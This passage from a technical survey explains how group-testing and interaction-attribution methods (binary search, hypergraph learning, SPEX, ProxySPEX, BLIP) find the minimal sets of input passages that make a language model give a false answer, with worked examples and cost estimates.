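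Large groups can also cause errors. Aldridge and colleagues point out that many healthy blood samples can dilute an infected one until the test misses it. Similarly, a planted sentence could lose its effect among 400 others, and the auditor would then wrongly clear the whole group. An auditor who has found one trigger can check for dilution by testing it together with many cleared units.

### Triggers that need several units

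In the general model, the input contains minimal triggers of any size, and a test gives a "yes" if the tested set contains every unit of at least one of them. The classical model is the special case where every trigger has one unit. Torney first extended group testing this way in 1999, according to *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025). Biologists and chemists use the model to find out which substances in a mixture react with each other.

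The problem has several names. *Group testing for complexes* refers to sets of items that only work together. *Learning a hidden hypergraph* treats the units as points and each trigger as an edge, which in a hypergraph can join any number of points. *Learning a monotone DNF* (disjunctive normal form) treats the behaviour as a logical formula. If passage 14 in the running example also caused the false answer by itself, the formula would be

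(3 and 11) or 14.

Every monotone behaviour has exactly one such formula without redundant parts, and it lists the minimal triggers. An auditor who knows all the minimal triggers can therefore predict the result for any of the 65,536 sets of passages.

D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, prove that about

s · l · log₂ n

tests are enough to find at most s triggers of at most l units each. A counting argument shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their result assumes that every test is correct, that the behaviour is monotone, and that the auditor knows limits s and l that are very small compared with n.

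The formula also leaves out terms that depend on s and l but not on n, and in an audit these can be larger than the terms it includes. For five triggers of four sentences each in a file of 800 sentences, the formula gives 193 tests. But the method also tests combinations of the units it has found, and 20 units have 6,195 combinations of up to four. The formula is a better guide for two or three short triggers in a very long input.

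Some files have a structure that makes the problem easier. Suppose ten passages name the officer, ten others report the use of force, and the model gives the false answer whenever it sees at least one of each. There are 100 minimal triggers, but only 20 passages to find. *Concomitant Group Testing* (Bui and Scarlett, 2023) studies this case, where a "yes" requires at least one unit from each of several separate groups. For two groups of sizes s₁ and s₂, Bui and Scarlett need on the order of s₁ log(n/s₁) + s₂ log(n/s₂) tests, which grows with the number of passages to find rather than the number of pairs.

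Once the auditor has found one pair, they can keep its report of force in every test, so that any passage naming the officer completes a trigger. Finding the other nine passages that name the officer is then a classical group testing problem. The auditor can find the remaining reports of force in the same way, by always keeping a passage that names the officer.

### Listing every trigger in the example

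Suppose passage 14 of the running example now names the officer outright. The minimal triggers are then {3, 11} and {14}, and no single passage is necessary, because removing any one passage leaves at least one trigger intact.

The auditor starts with the binary search for a single trigger, adding passages from the front. The search takes the same 9 tests as before and returns {3, 11}, because the first round discards every passage after 11, including 14. To look for another trigger, the auditor removes passage 3 from the full file, which breaks the known one. The other 15 passages still give the false answer, so they contain a trigger.

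The new search can reuse an earlier result. Passages 1 to 10 together gave a "no", so the passage that completes the new trigger must be one of passages 11 to 16.

| Purpose | Sets tested | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Find a first trigger | nine tests, as before | {3, 11} |
| Look for another | all except 3: yes | there is another trigger |
| Find it | 1–13 except 3: no; 1–14 except 3: yes; 14: yes | {14} |
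| Prove the list complete | all except 3 and 14: no; all except 11 and 14: no | no other trigger |

Two last tests prove that {3, 11} and {14} are the only minimal triggers. One tests the file without passages 3 and 14, and the other tests the file without passages 11 and 14. Both give a "no". Another minimal trigger could not contain passage 14, and it could not contain both 3 and 11, because a minimal trigger never contains another trigger. It would therefore lie within at least one of the two sets tested, and by monotonicity that set would have given a "yes".

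Both tests are necessary. If passages 3 and 5 also formed a trigger, the test without passages 3 and 14 would miss it, but the test without 11 and 14 would give a "yes". The auditor would then search for a single trigger among the passages left in the second test, add {3, 5} to the list, and work out new last tests.

The whole procedure takes 15 tests and sends 126 passages to the model. At Fable 5's list price and 500 tokens per passage, the input costs 63 cents. The last tests also show the developer that removing either passages 3 and 14 or passages 11 and 14 stops the false answer. This holds even if the behaviour is not monotone.

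The proof that the list is complete depends on monotonicity. If passage 5 alone caused the false answer but passage 6 corrected it, both of the last tests would include the two passages, and the auditor would miss {5}. A false "no" is also more harmful here than in the search for one trigger, because the auditor would stop with an incomplete list, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a "no" in the last tests than in the rest of the search.

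### Why the last tests can multiply

Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, use the same kind of last test for any number of triggers. The auditor removes one unit from each known trigger, keeps everything else, and repeats this for every possible choice of units. If s triggers have l units each and share none, there are l^s choices. That makes 8 tests for three triggers of two units, 1,024 for five triggers of four, and 59,049 for ten triggers of three. Each test sends nearly the whole file, so on a file of 100,000 tokens the 1,024 tests would cost more than $1,000 even if each took only one call.

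Abasi and colleagues show that choosing tests more cleverly cannot always avoid this growth. Suppose the auditor knows five separate triggers of four units each. A sixth trigger might consist of three units from each of the five. A test can reveal it only by including all 15 of its units and leaving out the fourth unit of each known trigger, because otherwise a known trigger would cause the "yes". Each of the 1,024 possible triggers of this kind needs its own test.

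A real file is unlikely to contain a trigger spread so evenly over the known ones. An auditor who only wants to rule out further triggers of one or two units needs far fewer tests. With ten known triggers of three units each, a program can draw 20 sets at random, each leaving out one unit from every known trigger. Before calling the model, it checks that every pair of units in the file appears together in at least one set. A random draw passes this check with probability about 0.99. If all 20 tests give a "no", the auditor has ruled out any other trigger of up to two units, again assuming monotonicity. Abasi and colleagues use similar designs for triggers of any limited size.

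The number of last tests depends on how the triggers overlap. A set of units is a *blocking set* if removing all of it breaks every known trigger but removing only part of it does not. The auditor needs one last test per blocking set. If every trigger is a single unit, the only blocking set is the set of all these units. In the file with ten passages naming the officer and ten reporting force, the 100 triggers have two blocking sets, one for each group of ten.

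Theory also shows this relationship. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) reports Domingo's result that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of a formula combining the list of triggers with the list of blocking sets. Many triggers are therefore manageable if there are few ways to block them all.

Angluin's 1988 method avoids last tests by assuming more help is available. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how the method builds the list one trigger at a time, using two kinds of question. The first is an ordinary test, and the second is whether the list is complete. If it is not, the answer includes a set of units for which the list predicts the wrong result. An auditor has nobody who can answer the second question, but can compare the list's predictions with the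 results on random sets. If they agree on 100 random sets, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the list predicts at least 97 percent of such sets correctly. A trigger of ten units could still go unnoticed, because random sets rarely contain all ten.

### Adaptive and all-at-once designs

All the searches so far are *adaptive*: each test depends on earlier results. In a *non-adaptive* design, the auditor chooses every set in advance and can send all the calls in parallel. Running tests in parallel saves little time when each takes ten seconds, because 22 tests in sequence finish in under four minutes. But if each test runs an agent for an hour, 22 tests in sequence take almost a day.

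Chan and colleagues analyse a simple all-at-once design for the classical model. The auditor decides at random whether to put each unit in each group, clears every unit that appears in any group that got a "no", and reports the rest. If answers can be wrong, the auditor also reports units that appear in only a few such groups.

For two planted sentences among 800, suppose each group includes every sentence with probability one third. A test rules out a given harmless sentence with probability 4/27, because the group has to include that sentence and neither of the planted ones. After 71 tests, the chance that any harmless sentence has not been ruled out is at most 1 percent. The adaptive search needs 22 tests and leaves no harmless sentence in doubt. With only 16 passages, the auditor may as well test each one alone, in parallel.

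A second round recovers much of the difference. After 30 random groups, six or seven harmless sentences remain on average, in addition to the two planted ones. Testing each of these alone brings the total to about 39 tests, roughly half as many as Dorfman's method takes. Aldridge and colleagues report that Dorfman's method was the most widely used form of group testing for Covid-19, partly because it needs only two rounds and the laboratory tests were slow. For noisy tests, Scarlett proves that two or three rounds can come close to the theoretical limit when d is small compared with n.

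All-at-once designs need many more tests when triggers have several units. Austhof and colleagues cite a proof that finding m triggers of two units in a single round can take on the order of m² log n tests, or n² if that is smaller. They show that about m log n tests are enough when the triggers are scattered at random. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) presents a method that uses a similar number of tests for random triggers of three units and reduces the computing time for interpreting the results. The reduction helps an auditor little, because calls usually cost far more than computation. It is also doubtful that the triggers in a case file are scattered at random, since several may share the passage that names the officer.

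A practical compromise is to search adaptively for each trigger, then run the last tests in parallel. The list of triggers found by the search determines all of these tests, so none depends on another's result.

### Use in audits of language models

A search of arXiv and the wider web in early December 2026 found no published audit of a language model that used group testing with yes-or-no tests on groups of units and a procedure for recovering all the triggers. Some related work shares part of this approach. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose which parts of a context to test next, which saves up to 30 percent of the model queries. But it measures how probable the original answer remains, and looks for the most influential parts instead of a complete list of triggers. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues,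 2025) also attributes an output to parts of a long context. Another method, which measures interactions with the Möbius transform, borrows designs from group testing.

The open-source tool *poolcheck*, listed on ecosyste.ms, closely follows the classical model, but uses it to find faulty reasoning steps rather than triggers. It asks a judge whether any step in a group contains a mistake, and uses the answers to locate the faulty steps.

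Zhou and colleagues decided against listing every minimal trigger of a refusal, mainly because it would take too many model queries. They add that one trigger is enough for their purpose of testing and repairing refusals, and that reporting one per prompt makes models easier to compare. They are right about the number of queries when a prompt has many separate triggers, but finding a few short ones is practical. If the behaviour is monotone, finding three separate two-sentence triggers in an 800-sentence file and proving the list complete takes at most 80 tests, or about 300 calls at 3.7 calls per test.

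## When parts of the input combine, substitute or cancel

A natural first experiment on a long input is to remove one passage, test the rest, put the passage back and go on to the next. This *leave-one-out* test differs from one-by-one removal, where a passage that makes no difference stays out. Leave-one-out takes n tests, which the auditor can run in parallel, and finds exactly the needed units. Those units may or may not form a trigger, depending on how the passages interact.

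### Three kinds of interaction

Passages *combine* when they have an effect only together, as passages 3 and 11 do in the running example. Leave-one-out flags both, and together they are the minimal trigger. Testing each passage alone would find nothing.

Passages *substitute* for each other when either can produce the behaviour without the other. If passage 14 triggers the false answer alone, and passages 3 and 11 trigger it together, no single passage is needed. The false answer then persists in all 16 leave-one-out tests, so they flag nothing. One-by-one removal still finds a trigger because each deleted passage stays out. Working from the front, it deletes 3 and 11 while 14 is still present, then has to keep 14. Working from the back, it deletes 14 before testing 11 and 3, so it has to keep both.

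Passages *cancel* when one removes the effect of another. Suppose passage 14 has no effect after all, passage 7 is a memo stating that a different officer signed the incident form, and passage 9 withdraws that memo. The model gives the false answer when the input contains passages 3 and 11, unless it also contains 7 without 9. The full file contains all four, so the false answer appears. Leave-one-out flags passages 3, 9 and 11, because removing any one of them stops the false answer. Removing passage 9 has this effect because the memo is then no longer withdrawn. The minimal trigger is {3, 11}, because passage 9 is needed only when the memo is present.

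| Interaction | Passages that trigger it alone | Passages flagged by leave-one-out | Minimal triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 combine | none | 3, 11 | {3, 11} |
| 14 substitutes for 3 and 11 | 14 | none | {3, 11} and {14} |
| 7 cancels, 9 restores | none | 3, 9, 11 | {3, 11} |

In the cancelling case, both results are correct. Leave-one-out shows which passages someone could delete from this particular file to stop the false answer. The minimal trigger shows which passages produce the answer by themselves, and it is the better guide to whether the model will repeat the error on other files, which probably contain neither memo. The set {3, 9, 11} is the smallest certificate. These three passages produce the false answer whatever else the auditor keeps, because passage 7 has no effect when passage 9 is present.

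If a needed unit lies outside a trigger, as passage 9 does, the two results disagree. Provided the tests are correct, this disagreement proves that the behaviour is not monotone, because every trigger of a monotone behaviour contains all the needed units.

Neither result includes passage 7, which suppresses the answer. The auditor can find it with a few more tests. Passages 3 and 11 alone give a "yes", and the file without passage 9 gives a "no". If the auditor adds the other 13 passages to {3, 11} in order, the false answer must disappear at some point, and binary search finds such a point in at most four tests.

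Cancelling also makes the result of one-by-one removal depend on the order. A single pass from the front deletes passage 7 before it reaches passage 9 and ends with {3, 11}, while a pass from the back reaches passage 9 first, has to keep it, and ends with {3, 9, 11}.

### How often language models are monotone

Combining and substituting are compatible with monotonicity, but cancelling is not. Lin and colleagues, who measure most directly how often cancelling happens, distinguish two forms of monotonicity. A *strongly monotone* behaviour is monotone in the usual sense. A behaviour is *weakly monotone* if, for every trigger, the auditor can add the remaining units one at a time in at least one order without ever losing the behaviour. The cancelling example is not strongly monotone, but it is weakly monotone because the auditor can add passage 9 before passage 7.

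They tested three models on questions about scientific papers (the Qasper dataset) and about Wikipedia articles (NL_DEV and HotpotQA).

| Model | Strong, Qasper | Strong, NL_DEV | Strong, HotpotQA | Strong, average | Weak, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 97% | 87% | 88% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| gpt-4o | 98% | 93% | 91% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| gemini-2-flash | 95% | 88% | 81% | 88.0% | 96.7% |

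For every model, the strong figure is higher on Qasper than on NL_DEV or HotpotQA. About 72 percent of Qasper questions need only one step of reasoning, compared with 42 percent in NL_DEV and 8 percent in HotpotQA. Answers that depend on several facts may be easier to disturb with extra text, but three datasets are too few to establish this.

To compute the strong figure, Lin and colleagues randomly enlarged each question's trigger into 100 sets, with sizes spread evenly from one sentence more than the trigger to one sentence fewer than the full text, and averaged the share of sets that kept the answer. They present this average as the percentage of strongly monotone tasks, but it does not measure that. If every question lost its answer on 10 of its 100 sets, the figure would be 90 percent even though no question would be strongly monotone. The cancelling example would score about 81 percent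 under this protocol.

How these exceptions are distributed matters when planning a search. Suppose a search runs ten tests on sets that contain a trigger, and each test has a 10 percent chance of giving a "no" anyway. If these exceptions are independent, the search has a 65 percent chance of including at least one. If they are concentrated in a tenth of the questions, most searches include none. The published averages are consistent with either case. Some of the exceptions may also be errors by the judge.

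For the weak form, the researchers started from one trigger and tried to build up the full text one sentence at a time, backtracking when no next sentence worked. If they hadn't reached the full text after 500 tests, they counted the question as not weakly monotone. The reported share of weakly monotone questions could therefore be too low, especially for long texts. A text of 9,000 tokens has perhaps 350 sentences, so the search would use most of the 500 tests even if every sentence worked the first time. The share could also be too high, because the definition covers every trigger and the researchers checked only one per question.

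### Why the weak form is not enough

According to Theorem 1 of the same paper, every 1-minimal trigger of a weakly monotone behaviour is also subset-minimal. If that were true, the weak figures would mean that a 1-minimal result almost never contains a smaller trigger. But the theorem is false as stated, as a text of four sentences, a to d, shows. Suppose the model reproduces its answer on exactly these sets:

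{a}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}.

This behaviour is weakly monotone. From {a}, the auditor can add d, then b, then c without losing the answer. This path also passes through {a, d} and {a, b, d}, and {a, b, c} needs only d to reach the full text. Yet {a, b, c} is 1-minimal without being subset-minimal. Removing any one of its sentences loses the answer, but {a} alone reproduces it.

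The proof wrongly assumes that there is a path from the smaller trigger to the larger one. The definition guarantees only a path from each trigger to the full text, and that path may not pass through the larger trigger. In the example, the path from {a} goes through d and never reaches {a, b, c}. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's four-sentence illustration because all its triggers lie on a single path.

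The theorem does hold under strong monotonicity, because every set between two nested triggers is then also a trigger. It would also hold under a definition that required a path between every pair of nested triggers, but the experiments did not measure that property. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the figures of 97 to 99 percent for weak monotonicity how often a 1-minimal trigger is subset-minimal.

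A search can fall into this trap if it removes the last sentence first, because it then deletes d and ends with {a, b, c}. If it starts from the front and repeats its passes until nothing changes, it deletes c, then b, then d, and ends with {a}. When the result is small, settling the remaining doubt takes few tests. For {a, b, c}, three more tests, on a, b and c individually, would complete the check.

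### Coefficients for interactions

Another way to deal with interactions is to measure them. Let g(S) be a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour on a set S, such as the log-probability of its original answer, or simply the yes-or-no value f(S). The *Möbius coefficient* of a set T is the part of the score that appears only when all units in T are present and that no smaller group explains:

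m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) g(S), summed over all subsets S of T.

For two units x and y, this gives

m({x, y}) = g({x, y}) − g({x}) − g({y}) + g(∅).

The table applies the formula to yes-or-no results for two units.

| Relation | f(∅) | f({x}) | f({y}) | f({x, y}) | m({x}) | m({y}) | m({x, y}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y combine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x and y substitute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
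| y cancels x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A positive coefficient for the pair means that the units do more together than separately. A negative one can mean that the units substitute for each other or that one cancels the other. The single coefficients distinguish these cases, because two substitutes each have an effect alone, while a unit that only cancels has none.

Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S gives g(S). In the cancelling example, only three of the 65,536 coefficients are nonzero: 1 for {3, 11}, −1 for {3, 7, 11} and 1 for {3, 7, 9, 11}. These three describe the whole behaviour, including the effect of passage 7.

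*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) computes these coefficients for a small model that rates film reviews. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair has a strongly positive one. The coefficients add up to a score of 0.98 for the whole sentence. Without "never", the score falls to −0.96.

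*Fourier coefficients* contain the same information in a different form. Each one uses the scores of all 2^n sets:

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| g(S).

If x and y combine and are the only units, then F(∅) = F({x, y}) = 1/4 and F({x}) = F({y}) = −1/4, whereas the Möbius form has a single coefficient of 1. In general, a lone trigger of k units spreads over 2^k Fourier coefficients of size 1/2^k, so large triggers are hard to see in the Fourier form.

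The Fourier form works better when the scores are noisy, because each coefficient is an average, in which errors partly cancel out. The Möbius coefficient of a pair adds and subtracts four scores, so if their errors are independent, its typical error is twice that of a single score. For a set of five units, it uses 32 scores, and the error grows almost sixfold. An auditor can still calculate the Möbius coefficients from the Fourier ones afterwards, since m(T) is (−2)^|T| times the sum of F(S) over all sets S that contain T.

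### Finding the coefficients with group tests

Computing all the coefficients takes 2^n tests, and the exponential lower limits rule out a general shortcut for arbitrary behaviours. Practical methods therefore assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few coefficients are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption for language models, reporting that a small fraction of interactions have relatively large values and most are close to zero, but the number needed can still be large. On three models with about 20 input units each, *Learning to Understand* needed up to a few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients for a nearly perfect fit.

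Its method assumes that at most K coefficients are nonzero, that each involves at most t units, and that the sets of units they involve are random. The auditor forms several overlapping groups of units and tests every way of removing whole groups. For each combination of groups, a program then uses the results to calculate the sum of the coefficients of all interactions that contain units from all of those groups and no others.

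If a sum contains just one coefficient, further tests can identify the units in that interaction. The auditor repeats the tests with some extra units removed. The sum drops to zero if the interaction includes any of those units, and otherwise stays the same. This is a classical group test, so about t log n repetitions are enough. The method repeats the whole procedure with three different groupings. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which often leaves another coefficient alone in its sum.

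The number of tests is proportional to K · t · log n, and the auditor can run them all in parallel because the design is fixed in advance. In a simulation with 1,000 units and 100 interactions of any size, the method recovered every coefficient using on the order of 100,000 tests, or about 10⁻²⁹⁴ percent of all possible sets. The method saves very few tests on very short inputs. For a simplified version of the six-word review with four coefficients, it takes 56 of the 64 possible tests.

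Triggers that can substitute for one another undermine the sparsity assumption. If the input has s separate triggers, the yes-or-no function has 2^s − 1 nonzero Möbius coefficients, because every combination of triggers needs a correction for double counting. Ten passages that each name the officer outright would produce 1,023 coefficients. Case files often repeat information in this way, so an auditor can't assume that a file with a few triggers has only a few nonzero coefficients. A graded score may be sparser than a yes-or-no result if each repetition raises it a little.

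### SPEX and ProxySPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Möbius method fails in practice because it amplifies noise. Its own method uses Fourier coefficients instead, and assumes that few of them are large and that the large ones involve few units, usually fewer than five.

SPEX also sorts interactions into sums, then repeats the tests with different groups of units switched, removing those that were present and restoring those that were absent. An interaction's coefficient changes sign if the switched group contains an odd number of the interaction's units. The groups come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so a decoder can work out which units belong to the interaction from the sequence of signs, even if noise has reversed some of them.

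The number of calls is about 3 · 2^b · 5 · log n, where b depends on how many large coefficients the auditor expects. For 12 to 36 units, this comes to 1,344 calls at b = 4 and 21,504 at b = 8, the setting in the main experiments. For the 16 passages of the running example, 21,504 is a third of the number of possible sets. The number of calls is high even for small inputs, but it grows slowly with n. For 800 sentences, it is 2,448 at b = 4 and 39,168 at b = 8.

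The researchers compared the fit's predictions with the model's actual scores on 10,000 random sets per input, and measured R², the share of the variation in the scores that the fit explains. On HotpotQA questions with 64 to 127 sentences of input, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, SPEX reached an R² of 0.63 after about 30,000 calls. The best methods that give each unit a single score and ignore interactions reached 0.53. With 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX reached 0.67, while a method that fits every interaction of up to three units reached 0.72. SPEX has the advantage on longer inputs, where listing all combinations takes too much computation.

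Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study an error by gpt-4o-mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model had to say whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found an interaction among four words, the two mentions of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers plausibly suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. They do not report testing the four words on their own, so the interaction is only a candidate trigger.

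A small Llama model answered the same question correctly 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark that pulling the lever may cause strain. In a follow-up test, deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8 percent. The sentence contributed to the error, but the model still got most of its answers wrong without it.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of calls by also assuming that when an interaction has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In samples from a review classifier and a model that matches images to captions, more than 80 percent of the sets one unit smaller than a leading interaction were also among the leading ones. Neither model generates text, so this is indirect evidence about chat models.

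A trigger whose units combine fits the assumption well, because the Fourier coefficients for all subsets of those units are equally large. An exception would be two passages that each produce a false answer alone but not together, because each reveals the other's error. With a yes-or-no score, the pair's coefficient is −1/2 and each passage's own coefficient is zero.

ProxySPEX tests random sets that each keep about half of the units. It then fits *gradient boosted trees* to predict the score. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they are good at learning interactions that build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX extracts the exact Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the experiments.

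The experiments used between 2 · n log₂ n and 8 · n log₂ n calls, which is 128 to 512 for 16 passages and about 15,000 to 62,000 for 800 sentences. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for an equally good fit. Its fit was 15 to 25 percent better than a linear method's on four datasets. Its trees performed worse in simulations where interactions did not build on smaller ones.

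In the running example, the input for 128 calls would cost about $5 at Fable 5's list price, and the input for 21,504 calls about $860. Binary search finds {3, 11} for 29 cents if each test takes one call. When outputs vary, each yes-or-no test needs repeating, but only a few times. The interaction methods also work best with log-probabilities, which a black-box service may not provide. An auditor can use a judge's yes-or-no verdict as the score instead, but each call then provides less information.

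In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) assess SPEX and ProxySPEX on a five-level scale of evidence. Yu helped develop both methods, but the assessment is cautious. Sanchez and Yu give SPEX partial credit for basic accuracy, comparison with human annotations and range of uses. They give it no credit for showing that different users would understand the results in the same way, or that anyone has acted on the results and confirmed a benefit. They also point out that researchers tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets and that complex interactions between words are hard to interpret.

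### From a fitted approximation to a tested trigger

SPEX and ProxySPEX return a formula that predicts the score of any set of units. To find a minimal trigger, the auditor should look for the smallest set with a high predicted score. A set with a large coefficient in the formula is not necessarily a minimal trigger. In the cancelling example, {3, 7, 9, 11} has a Möbius coefficient of 1, although passages 7 and 9 are unnecessary.

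Butler and colleagues describe an optimisation that can do this without further calls to the model. It converts the Fourier coefficients to Möbius form, represents each unit and each interaction by a yes-or-no variable, and adds constraints that turn an interaction on exactly when all its units are present. Standard software can then find the set with the highest predicted score for a given number of units. They used it to choose which units to remove, but an auditor can use it to choose which to keep, allowing one unit, then two, and so on until the predicted score is high enough. If the fit to the cancelling example is perfect, no single passage has a predicted score above 0, and {3, 11} scores 1.

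The auditor then has to test that candidate on the real model, because the fit is least reliable for small sets. Of all the possible subsets of the 16 passages, 79 percent contain between 6 and 10 passages, and only 120 subsets contain two. A formula can therefore have a high R² and still be wrong about every pair. If {3, 11} gives a "yes" and passages 3 and 11 each give a "no" alone, those three tests confirm a minimal trigger without relying on the fit. If the candidate gives a "no", the auditor can add more units in order of their predicted effect until the behaviour appears, then run an ordinary search within that set.

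A good candidate saves few tests in the search. If the fit narrows 800 sentences to 20 that contain a two-sentence trigger, binary search needs at most 12 tests instead of 22. Saving ten tests does not justify the thousands of calls needed for the fit, so these methods are useful mainly when calls are cheap and the auditor wants to understand the interactions themselves.

When only a few passages matter, an auditor can compute their interactions exactly. In the cancelling example, binary search finds {3, 11} in 9 tests, leave-one-out adds passage 9 in 16 more, and the search for the suppressing passage adds passage 7 in at most 4 more. Testing all 16 subsets of these four passages, with the other 12 passages removed, then gives every Möbius coefficient for the four without assuming sparsity. This takes at most 45 tests in total, about a third of the smallest sample that ProxySPEX would use.

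## Spending a limited number of calls

When outputs vary, each test takes several calls, so even a short search can use up an auditor's allowance. The total is easy to estimate in advance:

calls = tests × calls per test.

Suppose a file has 200 sentences, three of them together form the only trigger, and the behaviour is monotone. Each test takes the majority of nine calls. Removing sentences one by one takes 200 tests, or 1,800 calls. Gupta and Manoj's binary search needs at most eight tests to find each sentence and one more to check whether the kept sentences are enough. For three sentences, that is at most 3 × 9 = 27 tests, or 243 calls.

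A better search could not reduce the number of tests much further. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three sentences from 200, so by the counting argument no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than 21 tests. Any further large reduction in calls has to come from making fewer calls per test.

### Tokens and cached text

At 25 tokens per sentence and Fable 5's list price, one call on the whole file costs five cents for the input. If the trigger is sentences 50, 100 and 150, removing sentences one by one from the end costs about $45, and binary search costs about $5.

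Many providers charge less for the opening part of an input if they have recently processed the same text and stored the intermediate results. Lin and colleagues report that these cached tokens cost half the normal rate for gpt-4o-mini and a quarter for gemini-2-flash. The match has to begin at the first token, so deleting the first sentence makes the whole file count as new. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) calculate in *AttriBoT* that caching saves about half the computation in a leave-one-out test, because on average half the file comes before the deleted sentence. If cached text costs a quarter of the normal price, that lowers the input bill by about 37 percent.

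Deleting from the end saves more money because nearly all the remaining text is an opening stretch the provider has already processed. The binary search also benefits from this, since each test sends an opening stretch of the file, followed by the few sentences already kept, and the first control has already sent the whole file. At a quarter of the normal price for text already processed, the search costs about $1.30 instead of $5.

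Caching also makes repeated calls cheaper. If the input costs full price on the first of nine identical calls and a quarter of that on the other eight, the total input cost is the same as for three uncached calls. Caching does not reduce the price of the output. An answer of 100 tokens costs half a cent on Fable 5, or about $1.20 over 243 calls, so it is worth asking for short answers if this doesn't change the behaviour. Caching doesn't help an auditor whose plan limits the number of messages.

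### Screening with single calls

An auditor can make one call per test during a round of binary search and use nine-call tests only to check the result. Suppose the round picks sentence u. The auditor uses nine calls to check that the behaviour appears when the stretch ends with u, and nine more to check that it doesn't appear when the stretch ends just before u. If both checks pass, u is correct by monotonicity, even if some of the earlier calls were wrong. If either fails, the auditor repeats the round.

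If no call is wrong, the search takes 90 calls instead of 243: 27 single calls, 54 to confirm the three sentences, and nine to confirm the final set. The auditor can also confirm with Wald's test, which stops when one answer leads by three. The table gives approximate averages, assuming the auditor restarts each failed round.

| Plan for the 27 tests | Calls if 2% of single calls are wrong | Calls if 10% are wrong |
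|---|---|---|
| Nine calls for every test | 243 | 243 |
| Wald's test for every test | 84 | 100 |
| One call, then nine to confirm | 105 | 200 |
| One call, then Wald's test to confirm | 57 | 120 |

Screening saves calls when single calls are rarely wrong. If 10 percent of calls are wrong, the probability that all eight calls in a round are correct is 0.43, so most rounds include at least one wrong call, and using Wald's test on every step takes fewer calls. The auditor can estimate the error rate from a few repeated calls on sets of different sizes before choosing a plan.

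Confirming too little is risky. An auditor who runs the whole search on single calls and confirms only the final set needs 36 calls, but the probability that all 27 single calls are correct is 0.58 at a 2 percent error rate and 0.06 at 10 percent. At 10 percent, the final set would usually fail its confirmation, and the auditor would not know which step went wrong. The confirming calls also have to be new, because the search chose the set partly based on the answer to its first call, and counting that call again would bias the result.

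### Ranking the text before searching

Guessing which sentences matter can reduce the number of calls an exact search needs. It doesn't make the search less reliable, because the search still tests whatever it returns, so a bad guess only wastes calls. BLIP, a program by Lin and colleagues, works this way in two phases.

The first phase divides the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the model's answer. The ranking comes either from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, or from another language model that scores each block from 1 to 10. BLIP then looks for a short run of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer, in one of two ways:

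- *Bottom-up*: it tests the top block, then the top two, then the top three, and stops at the first success.
- *Top-down*: it tests the top half of the ranking and continues by binary search, which takes at most five tests for 20 blocks.

If the first k blocks are needed, the bottom-up search sends 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 blocks in total. The top-down search sends between 19 and 67, depending on where the run ends. The totals are about equal when k is around 8, so BLIP's adaptive version starts bottom-up and switches to binary search if the top eight blocks fail. An auditor whose limit is on calls rather than text should switch sooner, since the bottom-up search takes k tests and binary search takes at most five.

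The published pseudocode for the top-down search returns the last run tested, which may have failed, so an implementation should store the smallest run that passed.

The second phase deletes sentences from the surviving blocks, starting at the end to reuse as much cached text as possible. The sequential version tries one sentence at a time. The exponential version doubles the batch after each success, like the method of Marques-Silva and colleagues, but returns to one sentence after a failure. Both repeat their passes until no single sentence can be deleted without losing the behaviour, so the result is 1-minimal whether or not the behaviour is monotone. Lin and colleagues recommend the sequential version when fewer than about ten sentences are left, and the exponential version otherwise.

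If each passage in the running example is a block and the ranking puts passage 11 first and passage 3 second, the search finds the trigger in three tests: {11}, {3, 11} and {3}. If passage 3 is ranked fourth, the search takes eight tests, only one fewer than binary search without a ranking.

### What BLIP costs

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on five collections of documents with 500 questions each. The table gives the results of the version they recommend, which uses embeddings, the adaptive search and doubling batches. The last column shows how often gpt-4o gave the same answer when given only the tenth of the text most similar to the question, with no search.

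| Collection | Average tokens | Share of text in the result | Cost relative to the original question | Answers reproduced by the most similar 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 78% |
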